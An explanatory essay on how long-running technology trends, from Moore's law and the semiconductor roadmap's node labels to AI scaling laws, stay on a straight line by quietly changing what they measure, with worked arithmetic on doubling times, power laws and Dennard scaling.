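# Trends That Survive by Changing Their Metric, from Moore's Law to AI Scaling Forecasts

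## What is a trend made of, and what can change while the line stays straight?

A technological trend is a regular relation between what people get out of a technology and either time or what they put into it. The best known, Moore's law, is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The scaling laws of artificial intelligence, a newer family of trends, relate a language model's performance to the amount of computation used to train it. People use both to make forecasts because a relation that has held for a long time seems like a decent guide to the next few years.

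Both names have also come to refer to different quantities over time. A metric switch occurs when someone replaces the quantity in a trend's statement with another but still treats it as the same trend. Metric drift is a gradual change in what the trend's name refers to, caused by several small or unannounced switches. A chart may show no sign of either, and separating a trend claim into its parts helps show why.

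### The parts of a trend claim

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, began with the cost per component. Putting more components on one circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. At any given time, there is therefore a number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost of each. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, wrote that it had grown by roughly a factor of two per year, and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He therefore forecast 65,000 components by 1975. The line behind this forecast ran through five data points, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple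 Lives of Moore's Law*.

Few forecasts are as complete as Moore's. It has an input measure (the quantity on the horizontal axis, here calendar time) and an output measure (the quantity on the vertical axis, here components per circuit). It covers only circuits of the cheapest size, and it gives a rate and a range. The claim would be easier to defend if any of these were missing. Without the cost condition, for instance, a defender could cite the largest circuit anyone had built, whatever its price.

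AI scaling laws can be broken into components in the same way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with increases in model size, training data and training compute (the amount of computation used in training). *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) restates the result as a power law that held across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

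| Part | Moore's claim of 1965 | The scaling law of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Input measure | Calendar time | Training compute, data or model size |
| Output measure | Components per circuit | Error in predicting the next piece of text |
| Cases | Circuits at the lowest cost per component | Language models that write one piece of text at a time |
| Rate | Doubling every year | A fixed percentage cut in error for each tenfold increase in input |
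| Range | At least ten years, to 1975 | Several orders of magnitude |

Even an input measure that sounds physical can be ambiguous. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) argues that the compute in these laws should be read as "logical compute", whose practical burden depends on how efficiently hardware and software carry it out. Two developers at the same point on the compute axis may therefore have very different costs.

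The range is the easiest part of a trend to leave out. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of two formulas on the scores of two models in training. One formula rises without limit and the other levels off. The researchers fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the curves diverged and the unlimited formula predicted scores that were increasingly too high. Anyone who had reported only the good fit up to step 200 could have kept believing either formula.

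### Exponential growth, power laws and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. If it starts at 100 and doubles each year, it reaches 200, 400 and 800 after one, two and three years. Its doubling time is one year. A quantity N with doubling time T follows N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T).

Doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. The count grew by a factor of about 25 million, or 24.6 doublings, in fifty years, so it doubled every 2.03 years. Modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. In ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of 1,024 if it doubles every year, but by a factor of 32 if it doubles every two years.

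On an ordinary axis, a series that grows exponentially shoots upwards, and its early values are hard to tell from zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 200 is the same height as the step from 400 to 800. Steady exponential growth therefore becomes a straight line, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) explains with Moore's original graph.

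A logarithmic axis also makes big misses look small. On an axis that spans eight factors of ten, roughly what fifty years of transistor counts need, a chip with half the predicted number of transistors sits less than 4 percent of the chart's height below the line. *Moore's Law, past and future*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, similarly argues that the smooth climb of the famous transistor chart conceals real discontinuities, including the point in the mid-2000s when making transistors smaller stopped making them faster.

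AI scaling laws use a different relation, the power law, in which the output changes by a fixed factor each time the input *multiplies* by a fixed factor. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts a model's error by 10 percent. If the error is 3.00 with 1 unit of compute, it is 2.70 with 10 units and 2.43 with 100, and each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The formula is y = a × x^(−b), which gives a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

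The two relations often combine. If budgets grow so that compute rises tenfold every two years, the error in this example falls by 10 percent every two years, and a chart against dates shows a steady decline. If budgets stop growing, the decline stops too, even though the power law still holds exactly. So it matters which input is on the horizontal axis. When OpenAI published the prediction errors of its models in November 2026, it plotted them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but asked for the same plot against training compute.

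### Three places to spend compute

Developers of a language model can now spend compute at three points, and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The usual measure of success is the loss, and lower is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens.

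Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The scores can come from a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or from a record of which replies people preferred in a conversation. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of this stage. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says this explicitly, and includes solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn from RL. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study, is chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.

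Inference compute is the compute a model uses each time it answers. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and more steps take more compute. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes this as trading compute for performance at the moment of use. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces two OpenAI charts from 2024 that show the accuracy of the reasoning model o1 on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Accuracy rises with the compute spent on RL in one chart and with the compute spent per answer in the other, and neither quantity is the one on the horizontal axis from 2020.

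### Four ways to keep a line going

Imagine a lamp maker whose founder announces that the brightness of the firm's best-selling lamp doubles every year. In years 0 to 3, the lamp gives 100, 200, 400 and 800 lumens. The founder also charts brightness against total spending on filament research, and the two rise in proportion: one million dollars bought 100 lumens, two million 200, four million 400 and eight million 800. Then filaments reach their limit.

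The firm can change the input measure. Spending another eight million dollars on filaments would add almost no light, so the firm spends the money on reflectors and reaches 1,600 lumens. It then relabels the axis "research spending", and the new point, at sixteen million dollars and 1,600 lumens, falls exactly on the old line. But the original claim, that doubling filament spending doubles the light, has failed, and there is only one observation for reflectors.

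"Training compute" can work like the relabelled axis when it adds together pretraining and RL, which can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less total compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had concentrated on scaling the later stages of training on a smaller model. The term "scaling law" has also broadened. NVIDIA's *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI* uses "post-training scaling law" to cover fine-tuning and several other techniques as well as RL.

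Changing the output measure can also keep the line straight. If the lamp stays at 800 lumens while its price falls from eight dollars in year 3 to four in year 4 and two in year 5, light per dollar doubles each year. Scaling the new series to match the old one in year 3 extends the line through 1,600 and 3,200, even though the lamp is no brighter.

Such a change may be justified, since buyers might well care more about price. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's post on steve.blog, argues that customers want computing speed and storage, whatever the transistor count, and on that basis extends Moore's law back to electromechanical calculators. That is a fair point about customers, but it doesn't support Moore's own forecast, which concerned components on a circuit and began in 1965.

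In AI, whether you see progress can depend on which output you measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from RL. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points to little change in OpenAI's pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone watching only the loss would have reported a stall. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

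In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure, which would at least make changes of metric visible. But loss is an average, so it can hide differences between tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that as models grow, performance improves on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others, even where the overall loss follows a power law.

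Revising the rate is the hardest of the four changes to notice, because both axes keep their labels. Say the lamp reaches 1,600 lumens in year 5 and 3,200 in year 7, when the founder's rule predicted 12,800. A new employee who fits one line to the whole record finds a doubling time of 1.4 years, which looks plausible but describes neither the fast years nor the slow ones. The employee may never learn that the founder's doubling time was one year.

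Our World in Data credits Moore with observing a two-year doubling in 1965, and judges his prediction accurate on that basis. But his 1965 article had the number of components on a chip doubling every year, and he didn't change the period to two years until 1975. At the original rate, the 2,308 transistors of 1971 would have become about 2.6 billion billion by 2021, some 45 million times the actual figure. Moore never promised fifty years of yearly doubling, so he can hardly be blamed for the miss, but the rate that proved accurate was the revised one.

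Last, the lamp maker can change which cases count. The best-selling lamp stays at 800 lumens, but the firm introduces an expensive lighthouse model that gives 1,600 in year 4 and 3,200 in year 5. If the chart follows the brightest lamp in the catalogue, the line continues.

The standard transistor chart also follows record holders. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) plots the processor with the most transistors when its source lists several for one year, although the organisation elsewhere calls the figures averages. Moore instead used the circuits with the lowest cost per component. The two groups can have very different transistor counts. IEEE Spectrum reported that by 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but only a few chips came close to that number.

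The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives an example from AI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that opened in 2024. Epoch AI's capability index for the industry's best models began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, but splitting the data by company shows that the speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show a similar speed-up only in late 2025, when they were catching up and taking the lead. A line through the best model at each point passes from one company to another, so its slope in any given year may reflect the current leader more than the industry.

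Any of these changes can be honest. Reflectors do make lamps brighter, and a cheaper lamp is a better buy. The problem comes when someone uses the long straight line to predict its next point. The lamp maker's spending chart now has five points, and extending the line gives 3,200 lumens for another sixteen million dollars. But four of the five points are about filaments, and the firm no longer intends to spend anything on those. When a line continues after a change like this, how well can we predict its future from its past?

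## How did the meaning of Moore's law change after 1965?

Moore revised his law twice in fourteen years, and other people revised it several more times. In 2002 Ilkka Tuomi, then a visiting scientist at a European Commission research institute, compared these versions with the historical record in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He concluded that the law had never been valid. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil replied a year later that Tuomi had tested the wrong quantity.

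### From the cheapest chip to the most complex one

Moore forecast 65,000 components per circuit by 1975. For 1970, he expected circuits with about 1,000 components to have the lowest cost per component, a tenth of the 1965 figure. He thought the necessary technology already existed. Engineers could place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon, and raising yields (the share of circuits that work) required only engineering effort. His cost estimates covered manufacturing, and he wrote little about the cost of designing such circuits or the demand for them.

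Moore (1975) returned to the forecast in a conference speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He plotted the component counts of "complex integrated circuits" and found that they had roughly doubled every year. He had dropped the cost condition from 1965 and now included the most complex circuits on the market, whether or not they were the cheapest per component. He also expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

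Moore later gave a reason for treating the two kinds of circuit as one. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he recalled that the cost per component climbs steeply once a circuit passes the cheapest size, so the most complex circuit on sale should never be much more complex than the cheapest. This is a reasonable way to connect the two measures, but it depends on the shape of the cost curve, and the 1975 speech has no cost curve in it.

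Four years later, in *Are We Really Ready for VLSI?*, Moore (1979) called his curve an "envelope" and wrote that most new circuits fell well below it. VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, was the industry's term for the coming generation of chips with 100,000 components or more. Moore plotted Intel's products from 1977 and 1978, and few came near what he now called the "Moore's Law" limit. By Tuomi's reading of the chart, most were one to three orders of magnitude below it.

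Chipmakers had trouble deciding what to build. A memory chip repeats one simple cell, so it can use as many components as a factory can fit on it. Microprocessors had far fewer components, and Moore thought the industry could already make them two or three times as complex if anyone could define a use for the result. The labour needed to design a complex circuit was doubling every two and two-thirds years, and with inflation its cost doubled every two years, as fast as complexity. The design cost of each component therefore stayed level while its manufacturing cost fell. Because Moore's law was about the lowest manufacturing cost per component, it reflected less and less of a chip's total cost.

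Moore's 1975 chart also shows no circuits for 1965 to 1968, because he left out chips that fell short of the limit. He explained in 1979 that products near the limit had been hard to find in that period. Complex chips needed more leads than their packages could carry, and customers wanted hundreds of different parts in batches of ten to a hundred.

Mollick (2006), a management scholar who interviewed Moore, thinks the omission made sense on a chart of what manufacturers could do. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in the journal Science with the label "circuit complexity versus time of introduction". The label no longer described the circuits themselves as complex, and readers couldn't tell that Moore had selected them. Mollick traces the popular belief in an unbroken law largely to this article and a companion piece in Scientific American, although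 he admits the evidence is circumstantial. He also couldn't find exact counts for the missing years and had only Moore's word that they were lower than expected.

### Moore's arithmetic for 1975

Moore's evidence that his first forecast had come true ended with a single chip, a 16,384-bit memory made of charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which hold each bit as a small packet of charge. In his 1975 speech, he broke down the growth since 1959 by cause. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines and narrower gaps allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explained about 640-fold growth (20 × 32), but doubling every year from one component in 1959 requires about 65,000 (2^16) by 1975. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning better ways to reduce the wasted space between components.

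Tuomi objects to the figure of 65,000 components because Moore took it from the law he was checking, while the chip he offered as proof held about 16,000 bits. Moore attributed to cleverness whatever growth the other two factors didn't explain, so overstating the component count would also overstate the contribution of cleverness. Counting one component per bit gives a cleverness factor of about 26. Moore plotted the chip at about 32,000 components, and explained in 1995 that he had counted two per bit, which gives a factor of about 51.

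Moore had predicted ten doublings in ten years, and by his count the industry managed nine, or one every 13 months. Even counting one component per bit, it managed one every 15 months. That is impressive for a forecast based on a line through five points, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks is fair to write that it "held up", if he means the rate.

Moore's original condition, the lowest cost per component, is harder to satisfy. Intel sold the CCD memory for only a few months, so it was probably never the cheapest way to buy a component. An ordinary 16-kilobit memory chip, with one transistor and one capacitor per bit, also had about 32,000 components and appeared at about the same time. But Tuomi notes that dating that chip by sales volume, which should track low cost better than a launch date does, would put it in about 1983. The chip with the lowest cost per component may therefore have been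 years late in reaching even half of Moore's number.

The decomposition was still useful for looking ahead. Factors that multiply are easiest to compare as doublings: 20-fold is 4.3 doublings, 32-fold is 5 and 100-fold is 6.6. Cleverness therefore supplied a little over 40 percent of the growth. Moore rounded this up to half, and Tuomi, in a footnote, makes it two-thirds, which is too high. Moore argued that cleverness had little more to contribute, since a CCD has almost no wasted space, and he estimated that it could add one more factor of four. Without cleverness, the other two causes give 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years.

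Moore gave a reason for the new rate before the slowdown was visible, which makes the revision much better than a rate fitted afterwards. But the slowdown came sooner than he predicted. "I knew too much," he wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006). He knew that Intel was developing CCD memories of 64 and 256 kilobits, and he expected them to sustain yearly doubling for a few more years. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging could wipe out the stored charge. Intel never sold the larger chips, and growth slowed at once. Five more years of yearly doubling would have multiplied the component count by 32, while doubling every two years multiplied it by less than 6.

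### Where eighteen months came from

Neither of Moore's rates was 18 months, the figure that many people now attach to his name. "I never said 18 months," he told the interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* in 1997. (In a speech the same year he did expect processor *performance* to double every 18 to 24 months.)

Mollick asked other writers on the subject where the 18-month figure came from, and none could trace it. Tuomi reports Moore's explanation, which is that a colleague at Intel combined the two-year rule for transistors with rising clock speeds. Tuomi rejects this because clock speeds rose slowly in the 1980s, but his data fit the explanation better than he allows. They show a four-fold rise in speed over the first decade, which adds two doublings to the five from transistors. Seven doublings in ten years is one every 17 months. The figure may also have come from memory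 chips. According to IEEE Spectrum, their component counts doubled about every 18 months, while those of microprocessors took about two years.

Writers then used the 18-month figure with little regard for what was doubling. The semiconductor industry's 2001 planning roadmap defined the law as a doubling of components every 18 months, but its editors based their near-term microprocessor forecasts on a doubling every three years. After a decade, the first rate gives ten times as many components as the second. In 2000 an article in Physics Today gave the 18-month rate in the caption to a chart whose points doubled about every 26 months. As late as 2017 the computer scientist John Hennessy stated the law as a doubling of transistor *density* every 18 months, according to Design & Reuse's *Moore's Law's End Reboots Industry*.

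Other versions changed the quantity even more. Bill Gates spoke of processing power per chip, Al Gore of computing power in general, and the economist Robert Gordon of the falling price of computing power, but all kept the 18-month period. A chip's speed depends on more than its transistor count, a computer's speed also depends on its memory and disks, and prices depend on competition and demand as well as technology. Any of the new claims might still be true, as Tuomi acknowledges, but each needs its own evidence.

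He found little evidence of sustained doubling in processing power. Early on, it was usually measured in millions of instructions per second. Intel's ratings on this measure grew about tenfold in the first ten years, doubling every three years, but stopped rising for three and a half years after 1982. The measure also became less useful over time, since one instruction may handle a single bit or many. Standard test programs replaced it, but computer makers learned to write compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) tuned to the tests. Partly for that reason, the testing body revised its programs in 1992, and it deliberately made successive versions incompatible. Computing power therefore had no fixed unit that could show it doubling over thirty years.

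### Tuomi's test on Intel's processors

Tuomi started with the first and last processors in Intel's published record, the 4004 of 1971, which had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000, which had 42 million. If the count had doubled every 18 months, it would have doubled 19.3 times over that period, and the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, some 35 times the real number. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, only about a quarter too high.

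He then fitted trends to the processors in between. In the first decade, the count doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 family arrived in the 1980s, doubling took closer to 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it took about 54 months.

The series slowed considerably but still finished near a two-year line because of a late recovery, which came mostly from memory. In June 1998 Intel introduced a version of its Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it released another with 19 million, because it had moved the processor's fast working memory onto the same piece of silicon. At a two-year doubling time, an increase that large would take more than two and a half years. Most of the Pentium 4's transistors were also memory. Moore counted every component on a chip, so his definition permits this, but the line had come to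 describe a different mix of components.

Tuomi's rates also depend on which chips are counted. He included the many variants that Intel listed, including cheap and mobile versions, and a variant released years after the original with the same transistor count lowers the fitted growth rate. He cites the increase from 275,000 transistors on 80386 chips in 1988 to 1.4 million on a version of the 80486 at the end of 1992. That increase alone is a doubling roughly every two years, but his fit for the period that includes it gives a doubling time of 33 months.

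The choice of date matters as much as the choice of chip. Manufacturers demonstrated the one-gigabit memory chip in 1997, shipped samples in 1999 and expected volume production in 2003. A chart of Moore's law could plausibly use any of these dates, and Tuomi complains that most charts don't specify which they use. If transistor counts double every two years, a six-year difference changes the predicted count by a factor of eight. A chip with a quarter of the transistors predicted for the year it went on sale will fall exactly on the trend line if it is plotted at the date of a laboratory demonstration four years earlier.

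Choosing which types of chip to include can also straighten a plot. According to Mollick, by the early 1980s people treated the law as a rule about memory chips and left microprocessors off the curve because microprocessors had fewer transistors. When microprocessors became too important to ignore, people included them again, often using speed as the measure. Mollick plotted processor speeds himself and noted that the fit improved when he removed two chips for economy computers.

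Mollick did find a regular trend when he kept to one product and one measure. Across 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months, and the trend accounted for 76 percent of the variation. This is decent evidence for an exponential trend in memory density, but it isn't evidence for Moore's 1965 claim. Mollick himself writes that the law "is only a label assigned to these trends after the fact".

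He thinks competition kept the pace steady. Before the late 1970s, a few late American firms could delay a generation of memory chips. Then Japanese manufacturers brought out 64-kilobit chips almost two years ahead of most American rivals and took the market, so running late became very expensive. Moore told Scientific American that companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. Tuomi doubts that the law drove anything and instead credits a series of new uses for chips, from pocket calculators to the internet. On either account, the steady pace depended on market conditions, so a forecast that extends the trend assumes those conditions will last.

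### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil thinks the trend that matters is the growth in how much computing a dollar buys. He traces it through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last of these. When engineers could no longer improve one technology fast enough, they had a strong incentive to develop another, and on Kurzweil's charts computing kept getting cheaper through each change. On this view, slower growth in the number of transistors on a chip wouldn't refute the longer trend.

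Kurzweil's reply is serious because he had already charted computing per dollar across the twentieth century in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so he didn't adopt the measure in response to Tuomi's criticism. Computing per dollar is also closer to what buyers want. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year by the time he was writing. Tuomi counts an uneven doubling time against Moore's law, but under Kurzweil's theory, the doubling time should get shorter.

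Tuomi's price data are directly relevant here, but he miscalculated the halving times. A price that falls 41 percent a year halves in about 16 months. Tuomi gives 24 months, which is how long a quantity takes to double if it rises 41 percent a year. The same mistake lengthens his other halving times. The prices below are quality-adjusted, which means economists estimated what buyers pay for extra speed or memory and used the estimates to compare different machines.

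| Computers and period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time in Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktops, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktops, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktops, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, by another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The desktop figures come from one group of economists, and once the arithmetic is corrected, they support Kurzweil's trend. The halving time gets shorter in each period, and by the late 1990s it is under 18 months. The remaining estimate covers nearly the same years as the fastest of these, but its halving time is almost three times as long. Some other methods showed prices rising between 1995 and 1999. The evidence for Kurzweil's trend therefore depends heavily on how one compares a computer with its successor, and this problem can only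 get worse when comparing a desktop with an electromechanical calculator.

Tuomi is right that the popular version of the law, which uses an 18-month period and keeps changing what it measures, doesn't fit the record. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the price studies available around 1990 implied halving times of roughly 23 to 37 months, so people already quoting 18 had no good basis for it. But "never valid" is too strong for a two-year rule that comes within a quarter of the right answer after 29 years. Kurzweil has a plausible case that computing became cheaper at a roughly exponential rate long before the chip existed, but this doesn't support any forecast about components. His case also rests on only four changes of technology, a small sample for predicting a fifth.

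### A law that cannot end

Erik DeBenedictis of Sandia National Laboratories draws a more relaxed conclusion from the same history in *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017). He describes the law as a fluid idea that can't "end" and only changes form as the semiconductor and computer industries evolve. Fortune (2024) similarly told a general audience that the law is, strictly speaking, "no longer valid", but that this matters little because computing continues to advance.

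DeBenedictis's view is hard to fault as an account of how people use the phrase, but a law that cannot end is useless for forecasting. Someone who read Moore in 1965 could derive a number for 1975 and later check it, whereas a fluid law's number for ten years from now depends on a definition that nobody has written yet. Kurzweil's claim is easier to test, because it would be wrong if a dollar bought no more computing in ten years than it does today.

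Writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2015, Chris Mack also expected the law to change form again, with progress coming from putting different functions, such as sensors and logic, on a single chip. He thought this could be the most exciting form of the law yet, but warned that it would not offer the regular, predictable path of the earlier ones. A company might profit from adding one sensor to a chip and gain nothing from adding another, so there is no obvious quantity that would double every two years.

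## What happened to the semiconductor roadmap when its main measure failed?

By the 1990s hundreds of engineers were working together to extend Moore's law in a roadmap, a planning document that listed how small the parts of a chip should be over the next fifteen years. They summed up each generation of manufacturing technology in a single length, the node, measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). In the mid-1990s the node began to diverge from the actual dimensions of chips. The roadmap dropped it in 2005, but manufacturers still name their technology after it.

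### A forecast that its readers helped to fulfil

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, coordinated the first National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS) in 1992. After two more editions, it invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). According to the ITRS *Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts contributed to that year's edition. Slightly more than half worked for chipmakers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research consortia.

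Each edition centred on tables that reached fifteen years ahead. The 2001 tables have a column for every year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016, and their rows include wire spacing, clock frequency, supply voltage and the cost of packaging. The editors coloured a value red when nobody knew how to achieve it in manufacturing, and engineers called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". The editors thought the industry would reach some of the red values late and others never. They warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to assume that every number in the tables was on its way to production.

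Competitors had a good reason to write the roadmap together. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns), materials and test equipment. These come from different companies and must all be ready at about the same time. Suppliers must deliver early versions of their tools two to three years before production starts, according to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), and a supplier that guesses the date wrong can lose a lot of money. The roadmap gave everyone the same date, which made it safer for suppliers to invest and meant the tools were ready when chipmakers needed them.

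The roadmap partly caused the progress it predicted. The 2005 edition acknowledged that people sometimes saw it as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and called this partly right because companies measured themselves against it. The editors also set some numbers with this effect in mind. They based the headline targets partly on the business case for keeping up the historical pace, and in 2001 they had described such targets as a counterweight to the caution of the technical working groups. In 2005 they adopted 2012 as the year when factories would move to silicon wafers 450 millimetres across, a move the industry never made, and explained that the date was less a forecast than a way to focus the working groups on the problem.

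Competition could also push companies past the targets. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) describes firms that tried to beat the targets in the tables, which quickly put parts of the tables out of date. The 1994 roadmap had planned a new generation every three years, and the industry took about two. A forecaster who looked only at this record would have concluded that the roadmap was usually too cautious, which was true for lengths, where money and coordination could speed up progress, but badly wrong for clock frequency.

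### Why one number was enough

Shrinking every length on a chip to 0.7 times its previous value roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit. A square 100 nanometres on a side covers 10,000 square nanometres, while one 70 nanometres on a side covers 4,900, about half as much. Two such steps roughly halve the length and quadruple the density. This is why the generations are named 250, 180, 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nanometres.

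The two most important lengths on a chip were the half-pitch and the gate length. The half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next, and it limits how closely engineers can pack the circuit. The gate length is the distance current crosses inside a transistor, and a shorter gate generally means a faster switch. Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, an IEEE Spectrum article, that the two lengths were nearly equal for a long time. One number therefore indicated both density and speed.

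From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, memory makers brought out a new generation every three years, with a half-pitch 0.7 times the old one and four times as many bits. The finer lines only doubled the number of bits that fit in a given area. The other doubling had to come from better cell designs and larger chips, and the larger chips eventually became too expensive. In the late 1990s, many companies responded by shrinking their lines every two to two and a half years instead, so that chips wouldn't have to grow as much.

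### How the label came loose

In the mid-1990s, microprocessor makers began shrinking gates faster than everything else to increase speed. By 2001, engineers could reasonably have named a generation after any of several lengths. The ITRS table for that year lists a half-pitch of 130 nanometres for memory chips and 150 for processors, and a gate length of 90 nanometres as printed and 65 after etching. The editors named the generation after the memory half-pitch because memory had the tightest wiring, but they already wrote that the node "used to be" a straightforward idea.

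Two years later, in 2003, the node name itself caused confusion. Manufacturers announced that they were producing "90 nm" processors a year before the roadmap expected anyone to reach a 90-nanometre half-pitch. The half-pitch of the first metal layer on these chips was 110 to 120 nanometres. The ITRS editors asked about this and learned that the manufacturers were averaging the half-pitch with the printed gate length, which the roadmap put at 65 nanometres for 2003. The average of 65 and 115 is 90. By this method, a manufacturer could reach the next node by shortening gates alone, without packing transistors any closer together. The editors tried to protect their own definition by writing it as "hp90", for half-pitch.

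That lasted for one full edition. In 2005 the ITRS editors stopped using the term "technology node" and began to track memory, processors and flash storage separately. They did so because processors and flash chips now had features at least as small as those of ordinary memory, and flash designers had found ways to store more bits without finer lines. No single length could represent progress in all of these products, and the editors thought continuing to highlight one would be misleading. They expected other people to keep using the term and hoped those people would at least define it.

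Most of the industry kept the word "node" but stopped applying its definition. When Intel introduced its 22-nanometre generation in 2011, the transistors had gates 26 nanometres long, a half-pitch of 40 nanometres and vertical fins 8 nanometres wide. Paolo Gargini, who led the ITRS, told Samuel Moore that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning". Gargini also chairs the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), published by the engineering society IEEE. In the IRDS's 2020 figures, chips of the "5 nm" generation have a metal pitch of 36 nanometres, which would make them an 18-nanometre node by the old definition.

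The difference matters to anyone who uses the labels to calculate density. Going from 22 to 5 implies that lengths shrank by a factor of 4.4, which would multiply density by about 19. The half-pitch shrank from 40 to 18, a factor of 2.2, which would multiply density by about 5. The true gain may well be larger than 5 because better circuit layouts can also increase density, but nobody can calculate it from the labels.

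Chip generations were still named in nanometres, but the names no longer measured any particular feature of the chip. Manufacturers picked each new name by multiplying the last one by about 0.7, so the series would have continued smoothly even if the chips had hardly improved. The chips did improve a great deal, but the evidence for this comes from counting transistors, not from the names. A 7-nanometre processor has roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

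### Dennard scaling, and what replaced it

Smaller transistors had also been faster and used less power, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. If engineers multiply all the lengths in a transistor and its supply voltage by 0.7, its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) also falls to 0.7 times its old value, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half, of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses half the power, so the chip runs 40 percent faster without getting hotter.

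The voltage does most of the work in this calculation. If it stays where it is, the same shrinkage gives a very different result.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 times | 2 times |
| Switching speed | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | Unchanged |
| Power per unit of area | Unchanged | 2 times |

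Engineers couldn't keep lowering the voltage because transistors leak current. A transistor that runs on a lower voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, and as that threshold falls, the current that leaks through it when it is off rises steeply. Very thin insulating layers also leak. By the mid-2000s, this leakage had nearly stopped voltages from falling, and chips already produced close to the most heat that affordable cooling could remove. Designers could still double the number of transistors, but they could no longer run all of them faster.

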